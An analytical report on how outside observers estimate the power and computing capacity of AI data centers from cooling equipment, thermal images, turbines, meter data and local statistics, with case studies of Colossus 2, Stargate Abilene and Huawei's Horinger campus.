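The model can't estimate a site's capacity without cooling units to count. The main example is Amazon's standard data center, whose cooling system Epoch AI says is outside the model's scope. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found no outdoor chillers, dry coolers or cooling towers at an Amazon campus in Manassas, Virginia, whose largest building has 50 MW of IT power. They believe the buildings draw in outside air through slats in the walls and blow it out through fans on the roof.

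Other companies do this too. Microsoft's 48 MW "Ballard" design filters outside air, moistens it if it needs cooling, and sends it through the server rooms. One such building near Phoenix, Arizona, has no cooling towers. Meta's older H-shaped data centers work similarly. Google cools a data center in Finland with seawater, and other operators send some of their heat to nearby homes.

Meta scrapped several unfinished H-shaped buildings to replace them with a design for AI. Buildings like these, without chillers or cooling towers, may become less common as racks grow denser, but analysts can't assume that they contain little computing equipment.

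### Using several sources at Abilene

Analysts check the cooling estimate against other evidence when they can. The six estimates for Abilene came from reports of the site's power capacity and from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and chips. The highest, 190 MW of facility power per building, is 1.37 times the lowest, so even at one of the world's best-documented sites, the estimates vary by almost as much as the usual margin of error.

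Epoch AI's figure for IT power at Abilene, 103 MW per building, came from the developer, Crusoe, and later evidence supported it. On an earnings call in September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six buildings, representing 618 MW, had gone to the customer, which Epoch AI notes is exactly six times 103 MW. This is a good check on Crusoe's figure but doesn't test the cooling model, and it may not be independent, since Crusoe and Oracle could both be quoting the same design figure.

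According to Epoch AI, a chip count is generally a better guide to IT power than cooling equipment, but it is harder to obtain. Analysts multiply the number of chips by the power that each chip's server draws, then add 14% for other computing equipment. For most sites, they don't know the number of chips and have to estimate it from power instead.

### Musk's gigawatt claim for Colossus 2

The cooling method had its clearest success in January 2026. On 17 January, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI replied two days later with an annotated satellite image. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch's finding that the site had about 350 MW of cooling capacity, too little to run its advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

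The mention of winter matters because this equipment works best in cold air. The gap is too large for the usual errors to explain. If the cooling model had underestimated the capacity by half, the true figure would have been 700 MW. Musk may have meant facility power, but at a peak PUE of 1.4, a gigawatt would still imply 714 MW of IT power. He could have been right only if the model's error exceeded its theoretical maximum or the analysts missed a lot of cooling at the site.

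The site's later growth also counts against his claim. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the completion of the first array of air-cooled condensers to April, when it estimates that the site had 490 MW of IT power. By mid-June the estimate was 946 MW, which implies more than a gigawatt of facility power. Counting equipment already on the ground was more reliable than predicting when the builders would install it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the site would pass a gigawatt in February. Epoch AI's later forecast of May, made in January, was close.

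In September 2025, Epoch AI's analysts counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. Epoch believes the site's first group of chips came online shortly afterward. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, describes that group as about 110,000 processors using about 210 MW. Epoch takes this figure to cover only the servers, and adding 14% for other equipment gives 239 MW of IT power.

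For June 2026, the cooling estimate was about 850 MW of IT power, and the estimate from the site's power generation was about 900 MW. The published figure of 946 MW comes from the filing, and the other two estimates support it. The cooling estimates were 10 to 16% below the filing's figures. This is encouraging, but the comparison wasn't a blind test, because Epoch AI's analysts chose which stage of construction to match with each figure in the filing.

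Musk's claim was easy to check with this method because the exaggeration was large, the equipment stood in the open, and the company had published the number and type of chips. If he had claimed 400 MW instead of a gigawatt, analysts couldn't have shown from the image that he was wrong.

### Countries that publish no permits

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American, and permits and company documents have helped its analysts correct their estimates for those sites. Computers turn electricity into heat in every country, so the physical basis of the method also holds in China, but the capacity figures for each cooling unit are less certain to apply there.

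If Chinese chillers remove more or less heat per fan than the products in Epoch AI's data, the model will be wrong in the same direction at every site that uses them. This is especially bad for a national total, because a shared error doesn't cancel out across sites the way independent errors partly do when some estimates are too high and others too low.

Climate also affects the estimate. The same chiller can remove more heat on the hottest day in Inner Mongolia than on the hottest day in Abu Dhabi, so an analyst who uses one standard rating for both will misjudge the capacity of at least one site. New designs, such as the shared water loop at Envision's Galaxy campus, are harder to account for.

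A government could reduce these uncertainties without the rival's permission. It could collect the specifications of Chinese cooling products, which manufacturers need to give their customers, and refit the model to them. It could also study data centers that Chinese companies use in third countries with better public records, such as ByteDance's in Malaysia. Chinese companies sometimes announce capacities too, but using those figures to test the model would mean relying on claims that the model is meant to check.

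Permits also describe planned buildings. Without permits, Epoch AI has a much less clear view of a site's future, especially before construction begins. Satellite images can still show cooling units as builders install them, but by then the site may be only months from operation.

The factor of 1.4 is probably too optimistic for China, where no one has yet tested the model against known capacities. At Huawei's Horinger campus, where Epoch AI estimates 170 MW of IT power, a factor of 2 would give a range of 85 to 340 MW. An analyst could tell from that range that Horinger is much smaller than the 824 MW Abilene site, but not whether it is larger than the 221 MW VNET site in the same region.

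## Telling whether a site is running and how much energy it uses

A count of cooling units gives the most electricity a site's computers could draw, but on a particular day they may draw far less. A finished building may have no racks in it, or the operator may have too few customers to keep full racks busy.

The gap may be wider still for a whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the AI work done in China, such as chatbots, video generation, surveillance and training, needs at least 558,000 H100e. It then divides that figure by the share of China's chips operating at a given moment to estimate the country's total. That share is a guess of 10 to 30%, based on conversations and on the range other people have proposed. At 20%, the total is 2.8 million H100e, close to a colleague's separate count of 2.7 million from chip shipments and other supply data.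 At 10% it would be 5.6 million, and at 30% 1.9 million. The total includes chips in transit or in reserve, so these percentages don't apply to a single running site. But they do mean that a government could count a rival's chips correctly and still badly misjudge how much computing the rival is doing.

Knowing whether a building is on is enough for some purposes, but estimating how much computing a rival has done over a month requires knowing how much energy it used, which is average power multiplied by time. A site that averages 100 MW for 30 days uses 72,000 megawatt-hours. Some of that runs the cooling, so dividing the total by the average PUE for the month gives the energy that went to the computers. The peak PUE used for capacity estimates is usually higher than the average because cooling takes more power on hot days. According to Epoch AI, Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025,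 while Epoch's default peak value for Google is 1.2. Using 1.2 instead of 1.09 would understate the energy that went to the computers by about 9%.

Observers mostly have to rely on fans, heat and exhaust. These depend on how much electricity a site uses, and training and inference turn electricity into heat in the same way, so observers can't use these signs to tell training from inference. Detailed records of how the load changes over time might distinguish the two.

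### Spinning fans, vapour and parked cars

Analysts concluded from a satellite image that two buildings at Meta's Eagle Mountain data center in Utah were running. As evidence, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars parked at the building entrances and colored marks on many of the cooling fans. It puts the site's IT power at 133 MW.

The colors appear because many satellites record each color band at a slightly different time. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (Keto and Watters, 2024) explains the effect for Planet Labs' SuperDove satellites. The camera's sensor has eight strips, each behind a filter that lets through one band of color. As the satellite moves, the strips pass over the same ground one after another, about 0.39 seconds apart, and software later overlays the bands. Stationary objects line up, but a moving object is in a different place in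 each band, so it has colored ghosts in the combined picture. In an image of San Diego, an aircraft on the runway appears three times, in red, green and blue. Boats move too slowly for their colored copies to separate completely, so they have a green leading edge and a blue trailing edge.

*Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) gives a delay of about 0.8 seconds between the blue and green bands of the same satellites. That agrees with Keto and Watters, because the red strip lies between the other two. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second shifts by about four pixels in 0.8 seconds.

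A cooling fan making two turns a second stays in place, but its blades go through more than three quarters of a circle in the 0.39 seconds between colors, so they are at a different angle in each. SuperDove's pixels, more than three metres wide, are too coarse to show this. Analysts need the same sharp commercial images they use for counting fans, which come from satellites with their own delays between colors.

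Keto and Watters warn that a stationary object high above the ground can also have colored edges and be mistaken for a moving one, because the satellite records each band from a slightly different position. Clouds often appear to move for this reason. On a roof the effect is very small. With SuperDove's timing and a satellite 500 km up, a fan 20 metres above the ground would shift by about 12 centimetres, less than half the width of a 30-centimetre pixel. Everything else on the roof would shift equally, including fans that were switched off.

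Colored fringes are therefore good evidence that a fan was turning. They are weaker evidence that chips were working, because engineers also run the fans when they test a new building. A lack of fringes is even weaker evidence that a site is idle, because an operator may need only some of the fans in cold weather, and a four-bladed fan that makes exactly a quarter turn between two bands looks still.

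Keto and Watters tested the effect on aircraft and boats, where the motion was obvious, but not on fans. Epoch AI uses the fringes to estimate when buildings start running, but its published methodology gives no error rate for those estimates.

Vapour is an even less regular sign. A cooling tower gives off moist air, which condenses into a white plume when the outside air is cool enough. In an image from March 2026, Epoch AI took vapour above one building at Huawei's Horinger campus as a sign that the building was still running. The analysts saw no vapour above a neighbouring building, where a crane was still standing, and judged that this second building wasn't yet at full capacity. In summer, the lack of vapour would have been weak evidence. Chillers and dry coolers never produce such plumes, because they don't evaporate water.

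Parked cars are the weakest of these signs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they indicate only that staff are probably on site, and those people could be electricians finishing the building. Cars are more useful when fans are also spinning and the cranes are gone, and Epoch AI mostly uses them this way.

Analysts need a clear, sharp daylight image to see any of these signs. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger spanning almost three years, or about one every five months. Analysts can use these to date a building's start to within a few months, but they would miss a shutdown that lasted a week. A government with its own satellites could look far more often, except when clouds block the view.

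### What thermal satellites can see

Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces emit, so they also work at night. NASA's Landsat satellites and the European Copernicus programme provide free but coarse thermal images. Anthony Baker, chief executive of the British company SatVu, claims in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that his company's cameras are 30 times more powerful than theirs: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building."

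SatVu's pixels are 3.5 metres wide. If Baker's factor of 30 refers to pixel width, the free sensors have pixels about 105 metres wide, close to the 100 metres of Landsat's thermal sensor. A 50,000-square-metre building would fill about five Landsat pixels and about 4,000 of SatVu's. An analyst might learn from Landsat's image that the building as a whole is warm, and might be able to separate a row of chillers from the roof beside it in SatVu's.

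SatVu has had little time to demonstrate this. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. SatVu (2026) announced the launch of HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that commercial service started at the end of June. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the new satellite's first images, which show oil refineries in Cuba and India and a gas plant in Australia. The satellite photographed the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. This gives some support to SatVu's claim that heat images can reveal industrial activity early, although a refinery has much hotter parts than a data center.

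SatVu's evidence on data centers is older. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said it distinguished active chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones. The image almost certainly dates from 2023, because HotSat-1 had stopped working two years before the release and HotSat-2 had not yet launched, although the company described it as showing activity in "near-real-time". A bitcoin mine is a reasonable stand-in for an AI data center, since it also turns large amounts of electricity into heat. However, SatVu published no meter readings or operator's records with the image, so outsiders can't check whether the parts that looked dormant were off.

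The marketing goes further than this evidence. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises investors that its satellites can detect a data center starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. This is plausible for a site that the satellite visits often. The same text promises monitoring around the clock "regardless of weather", which can't be right, because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. After HotSat-2's launch, the Federation of American Scientists still listed thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

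A single satellite also can't watch a site continuously. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry *HOTSAT-2* lists an orbit 512 km high that crosses the equator at noon local time, so the satellite passes over most places near midday or midnight. SatVu plans eight satellites. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's hope that a future constellation could make up to 20 visits a day. To reach that number with eight satellites, each would have to observe the same site two or three times a day.

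Drones get much closer than satellites and don't have to wait for an orbit. Epoch AI sometimes uses their thermal images to work out when a data center started running, and SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* does the same for Stargate Abilene. However, such flights aren't possible over a rival's territory.

Governments may already have more detailed thermal images than any company, including SatVu, sells. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only with the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Better resolution would not remove the physical problem of estimating a site's power use from its heat.

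### Why a warm roof is a poor measure of megawatts

Suppose a data center draws 100 MW and has a flat roof of 50,000 square metres, about 220 metres on each side. The surroundings are at 300 kelvin, or 27°C, and the roof is 10 degrees warmer. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the extra heat from the roof is:

extra radiation = σ × area × (roof temperature⁴ − surrounding temperature⁴)

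Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Putting in the numbers gives:

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 50,000 × (310⁴ − 300⁴) ≈ 3.2 million watts

Real roofs radiate slightly less than this ideal formula gives, so the extra heat is about 3 MW. The data center produces 100 MW of heat, so a perfect measurement of the roof would capture about 3% of it.

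Most of the remaining heat leaves in air or water vapour. To carry away 100 MW by warming the outside air by 10 degrees, fans have to move roughly 8,300 cubic metres of air every second. A thermal satellite can hardly detect that air. Its sensor has to work at wavelengths to which air is nearly transparent in order to observe the ground, so it measures the metal beneath the warm air instead.

Energy use is even harder to estimate from a site's temperature when the site has cooling towers. Water absorbs about 2.4 million joules for each kilogram that evaporates, so a tower can remove 100 MW of heat by evaporating about 40 kilograms a second. The vapour carries the heat away, so the tower needs to be only a little warmer than its surroundings. A large data center with cooling towers could therefore look cooler from orbit than a smaller one with air-cooled chillers.

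Sunlight adds another error. Strong midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, or 50 MW across this roof. Even a white roof that absorbed a fifth of that would take up 10 MW, three times the extra heat it was radiating. HotSat-2 has mid-wave infrared sensors (SatVu, 2026), so some of the signal in its daytime images is reflected sunlight. Images taken around midnight avoid most of the error from sunlight, although a roof stays warm for some time after sunset.

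A roof's temperature also depends on the wind and on how well the roof is insulated. A poorly insulated roof on a 50 MW data center could be as warm as a well-insulated roof on a 100 MW one. An analyst estimating power from roof temperature would therefore mostly be guessing about insulation.

Thermal images are more useful for comparisons. If a building has four identical rows of chillers and only three are warm, the operator is probably not using the fourth. If every row is warm on one cold night and only half are warm on a later, equally cold night, the load has probably fallen. A government could also compare thermal images of its own data centers with their meter readings, one cooling design at a time. It could then at least roughly estimate how much electricity sites abroad with the same design use.

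A data center can avoid fans and towers by discharging warm water into a river, but this may be easier to detect in thermal images because the heat stays at the surface for a while, where a satellite can detect it. The National reports that SatVu's images of North Korea's nuclear research center at Yongbyon showed increased activity when nearby river water was cooling the reactors. A data center cooled by a river might be visible for the same reason.

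### Gas turbines and substations

Some data centers generate part of their own electricity, so outsiders can also count the generators. xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis is the best-documented example. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines. A photograph from 31 March 2025 showed 35. It was taken from an aeroplane, not a satellite, on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group.

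The Federation calls the extra turbines a clear violation of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began to remove them, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation argues that satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines in the first place. This seems right, because gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks and large air filters, stand in neat rows, and were easy enough to count in the October image.

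Like a row of chillers, the 35 turbines showed only installed capacity, and nobody could tell from the photograph alone how many were burning gas. Heat would be better evidence for turbines than it is for a data hall, because a turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air and a working stack should stand out clearly from an idle one. SatVu's images of the Al Zour refinery in Kuwait showed a flare stack, where refineries burn off waste gas, still active two weeks after a fire had shut the plant down.

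Emissions could also, in principle, be used to estimate how much power a site generates. A simple gas turbine releases roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 100 MW of generation produces about 50 tonnes an hour. Satellites have measured the plumes of large coal-fired power stations, but a 2 GW coal station releases around 1,800 tonnes an hour, about 35 times as much. In a city like Memphis, the turbines' plume would also mix with exhaust from traffic and factories. A sensor close to the site could measure it better, but a rival state is unlikely to allow one.

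All of this evidence covers only sites with their own generators. A data center that runs on grid power has no exhaust plume while the grid is working. The power station that supplies it may be hundreds of kilometres away and serve millions of other customers, or it may be a wind farm.

Nearly every large site has a substation, and its transformers are another possible source of heat. The heat from a transformer's windings rises with the square of the current, so at half load it is a quarter of what it would be at full load. Unlike the heat from a roof or a cooling tower, it doesn't depend on how the operator cools the building. SatVu lists transformers among the equipment it could distinguish at Rockdale. The method would be harder to use in China, where operators often put substations indoors, and anywhere else a substation serves both a data center and its neighbours.

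### Meter readings and power swings

The direct way to learn how much electricity a site uses is to read its meter. Utilities use meter readings to bill customers, and grid operators track large loads to keep supply and demand in balance. Some related information is public in the United States, such as the Memphis utility's figures for the power it supplies to Colossus. Epoch AI also uses announcements of large new customers from MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. These figures describe the power a utility supplies or plans to supply, but they don't record how much the customer used each hour.

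A rival's utility may publish nothing about individual customers, so a foreign government would have to get the records by espionage. It could recruit an employee, break into the utility's computers or intercept the data on its way to the grid operator. Stolen billing records might show the site's load every 15 minutes for months, including at night and under cloud, whereas a satellite pass captures a single moment. The government could then add up the energy directly instead of estimating it from the site's fans or roofs. The main omission would be electricity from the site's own turbines or solar panels, which doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

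Such records might also indicate what a site is used for. People use chatbots more when they are awake, so the load from inference should rise and fall over the day. A long training run should keep the load high day and night for weeks, with sudden drops when something fails and engineers restart the run. Neither pattern is reliable. An operator can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, or serve users in several time zones. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, and much of that computing is itself inference, because the model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well.

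Faster measurements could be more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step on a single job, calculating near full power and then drawing less while they wait to exchange results. If the chips in a 100 MW cluster fell to half their power during each exchange, the site's load would repeatedly swing by 50 MW within seconds. Servers that answer users' questions handle requests at different moments, so the changes in their power use partly cancel out. A strong, regular swing would therefore suggest training, which makes it the most promising outside sign for telling training from answering users' questions.

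Power swings would be hard to observe in practice. A meter that records an average every 15 minutes would smooth them away, so an observer would need an instrument that samples many times a second, on or near the line that feeds the site. Farther away, the signal would mix with every other load on the grid. Operators also have reasons to remove the swings, which strain generators and can disturb the voltage for other customers. They can do so with batteries or by having waiting chips do filler calculations, which would hide the pattern as effectively as a deliberate attempt to disguise the load. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists lists power swings among its methods, and the case for using them rests for now on how training works rather than on a demonstration from outside a site.

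### Electricity statistics in Ulanqab

Governments sometimes publish the total electricity use of a city's data centers. In Ulanqab, the Inner Mongolian city with the VNET and Galaxy sites, internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global article citing the local statistics bureau. That is an average load of about 920 MW over the 4,344 hours in those six months.

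According to the same summary, consumption was up 85.2% from the first half of 2025, when it must have been about 2.16 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of just under 500 MW. The city's data centers therefore added more than 400 MW of average load in a year, which would be too small a rise to notice in China's national statistics.

This figure measures the energy actually used, which satellites can't measure. But it covers internet data services in general, so it combines electricity for AI with electricity for storing photographs and running websites. By the end of 2025 Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects. Most were for AI, but the summary doesn't give their shares of the electricity, and some of the 84 may not have been running yet. Apple and Alibaba Cloud have both built there, and Alibaba Cloud opened its first data center in the city in 2020, before the current demand for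 AI chips.

Even so, analysts can use the total to check their maps. If Ulanqab's data centers ran at 60 to 80% of capacity, Epoch AI's usual range, an average of 920 MW implies 1.15 to 1.5 GW of facility power. Epoch AI puts the VNET site's IT power at 221 MW, which is about 310 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Even at full power for the whole six months, the site would have used only a third of the city's total. The first phase of Galaxy didn't open until August, so other data centers must have used the remaining 600 MW or more. An analyst who had mapped only VNET and Galaxy could tell from the total that most of the city's capacity was missing from the map.

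A site's location is a weak hint about its purpose. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud says that in China, training is moving west, where electricity is cheap, while inference is moving east to be near users. On that pattern, Ulanqab's growth would be mainly for training. But the city's 2025 plan promotes both uses, and a signal between Ulanqab and Beijing takes only about 4 milliseconds, too short for a chatbot user to notice.

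The statistics also come out slowly compared with the pace of construction. Builders can deliver a modular AI data center in Ulanqab in 100 days, according to Caixin Global, so a site could go from an empty lot to full operation between two half-yearly figures. Foreign observers also depend on the bureau to keep publishing the series and to define internet data services the same way each year.

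## From megawatts to computing power, and what that leaves unknown

Once analysts have an estimate of a site's IT power, they can calculate how many chips that power could run and how fast those chips could work. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Computing power = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip

Dividing the result by the peak speed of one H100 gives the site's H100e.

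The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead adds 14% for other computing equipment on the site. For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI combines the two into a single factor of 1.74. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt then needs 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, so a 100 MW site could run about 57,000 of them.

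The factor of 1.74 comes from an Nvidia server design, so it may be wrong for Huawei. Nvidia fits 72 chips into one rack, whereas Huawei's CloudMatrix system spreads 384 chips over 16 racks, according to Epoch AI. Connecting that many racks probably takes more networking equipment per chip.

SpaceX disclosed that the first phase of Colossus 2 has 110,000 Nvidia chips and 239 MW of IT power, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI credits the phase with 278,000 H100e, so each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers, estimated that they provided 200 MW of cooling, and concluded that this was enough for roughly 110,000 chips. That agrees with the figure SpaceX later disclosed, but SemiAnalysis already knew which chips to assume.

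Estimates of computing power can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but doesn't apply to most work. Its GB200 product also contains two B200 chips, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean the smaller number.

### Identifying chips from sales data

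A satellite image can't show which chips are in the racks. Unless the owner has announced them, Epoch AI estimates which chips the owner had recently bought and assumes they went into service one quarter after the sale. It assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025.

For Huawei's own sites, analysts can use estimates of its chip production. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would produce 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C model. Someone who assumed that a Huawei building opening late that year contained 910Cs would probably have been right.

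The same assumption is much weaker for 2026. Epoch AI estimates this year's production at 1.5 million chips: 750,000 of the new 950PR, 320,000 of the related 950DT, and only 430,000 of the 910C. The two 950 models use the same computing silicon and perform 8-bit operations about half as fast as an H100. The 910C runs at about 76% of an H100's speed, according to the technology site Xataka, so getting the model wrong could change the estimate for each chip by about a third.

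### Huawei's Horinger campus

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) summarize Epoch AI's study of one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimate that the campus has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI. The table shows Epoch AI's timeline, with running totals for the buildings in operation.

| Date | Development | IT power (MW) | Computing power (thousand H100e) |
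|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 lacks only some cooling towers | 0 | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 operational | 42 | 19 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 operational | 87 | 41 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 operational | 170 | 81 |
| 22 December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 operational | 216 | 104 |
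| 17 February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 operational | 351 | 141 |

Buildings 1 and 4 looked almost equally finished in February 2025, yet Building 4 started 11 months after Building 1. A shortage of chips could explain the delay, although Building 4 was also waiting for cooling towers.

The forecast dates are approximate. For Building 2, Epoch AI started from a September notice by the local government that the building had passed a completion step, then added three months for installing servers. For Building 6, it averaged the two years that earlier buildings took and the 550 days it expects for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu.

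Epoch AI also had to estimate how full the racks are. It used 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, but Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than that. (This figure is unrelated to the 910C's 76% of an H100's speed.)

The published power figures seem to already include this reduction, since 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW, almost exactly the forecast for the first four buildings. If so, the three buildings now running could support about 224 MW with full racks, and the 170 MW is an estimate of what Huawei has installed.

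Xataka reports that Epoch AI checked its cooling estimate against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. The 286 MW estimate falls between the two, but the substation presumably has to supply the cooling equipment as well as the computers. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 304 MW would support only 217 MW of IT power, which fits four buildings at 76% occupancy better than four full ones. The generators would support 164 MW at the same PUE. Both checks are consistent with a campus of roughly the estimated size, but they provide no evidence about the chips.

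Xataka reports an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Dividing 170 MW of IT power among them gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Together, the chips amount to 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the 1.11 million that Epoch AI then credited to Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100e, so Horinger's estimated total is now 5.5% of Colossus 2's.

### Computing per megawatt

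Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of computing power by IT power shows how much the chips matter:

| Site | Assumed chips | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,184 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 789 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 476 |

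A megawatt at Colossus 2 represents about 2.5 times as much computing power as a megawatt at Horinger.

The two Chinese sites' ratios differ by 17%, even though Epoch AI assumes 910Cs at VNET and mostly 910Cs at Horinger. Horinger's 910Bs don't explain all of this gap. Even if they drew as much power as the 910Cs and did no computing, leaving them out would raise Horinger's ratio only to about 513. The rest of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about the servers' power use, which gives some idea of how uncertain those assumptions are.

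The ratio also changes over time. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten. Computing power has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and IT power about 2.3-fold, so computing per megawatt at the largest sites has risen by roughly 40% a year. This estimate is only approximate because the two records don't always belong to the same site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar long-run improvement in the chips themselves, with performance per chip growing 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025.

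Huawei's performance per megawatt may not improve as fast as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 274 H100e per megawatt, because it assumes the building will use Huawei's 950DT chips. Nvidia claims its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. Even if buyers see only part of that gain, megawatts will soon become a worse basis for comparing American and Chinese sites.

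H100e is a theoretical measure, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to do less useful work than their H100e figures imply because their software is less mature. But H100e can also understate how well the chips perform at inference. A chip has to read the model from memory to write each part of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 950's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic but only twice the 950DT's memory speed. A rival's disadvantage could therefore be much smaller in serving users than in training.

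### How the errors multiply

The calculation for Horinger is a product of three estimates:

224 MW with full racks × 0.76 occupancy × 476 H100e per MW ≈ 81,000 H100e

The estimates are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the power estimate is within Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4, and the other two estimates are each within a factor of 1.3. (The 1.3 is illustrative, but for occupancy it would mean a range of 58% to 99%.) If all three were wrong in the same direction, the total error would be 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.4. The true figure could then be from 34,000 to 192,000 H100e.

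Independent errors would partly cancel out. To combine them, analysts can square the logarithm of each factor, add the squares, take the square root, and convert back from logarithms. This gives a combined factor of 1.65 and a range of 49,000 to 134,000. With a factor of 2 for power, which may be more realistic for an unfamiliar Chinese cooling system, the range would be 37,000 to 178,000.

Even 192,000 H100e would be only 13% of Colossus 2's computing power. But as with electrical power, an analyst can't reliably tell whether Horinger or VNET (123,000 H100e) is larger.

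These ranges also assume that the chips' manufacturer has been identified correctly. That assumption is safe at Huawei's own campus but less safe at VNET, where Epoch AI can only speculate that ByteDance owns the chips. If the VNET site held the same mix of Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, its 221 MW would support 262,000 H100e, more than twice the published estimate.

Analysts can use chip production figures to check whether an estimate of a site's computing power is plausible. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has built a 1 GW data center that will use only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. Z.ai's past work suggests that Huawei is the supplier. At Horinger's ratio, filling the site would take 476,000 H100e, or about 340,000 if the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026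 will total 880,000 H100e. A single customer is unlikely to get roughly 40 to 50% of that, so the racks are probably far from full. This check can't rule out foreign chips, which a buyer might have smuggled or stockpiled.

### What Horinger could train

The number of operations in a training run is a rough measure of its size. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger is 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second at peak. If a developer used the whole campus for 90 days and achieved 40% of that speed, the total would be:

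1.60 × 10²⁰ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations

For comparison, *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, lists Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶. On paper, a campus with a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity could carry out a training run as large as any on that list. It would still be far behind the frontier if training runs keep growing. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e, about 31 times what Horinger has.

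The 40% is an assumption, and probably a generous one for Huawei's software. The total also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's peak speeds can refer to 8-bit integers or 8-bit floating-point numbers, and most frontier training uses the latter. If a chip is fast only with 8-bit integers, its users may have to train with 16-bit numbers, which typically halves the speed and would reduce the total to 2.5 × 10²⁶.

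A single run also needs fast connections between all the chips. Epoch AI notes that buildings at one site may not share a network, and Horinger's Building 1 is in a different zone from Buildings 4 and 5. Using only Buildings 4 and 5 would leave 62,000 H100e, enough for about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A developer could make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, so an estimate of computing power alone doesn't set a limit on the size of a run.

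### Who uses the chips

The calculation also assumes that one developer has the whole campus, but Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a variety of users. Huawei's documents describe the servers as designed mainly for training and inference with large models. This supports the view that much of the campus is for AI but doesn't show how Huawei divides the work.

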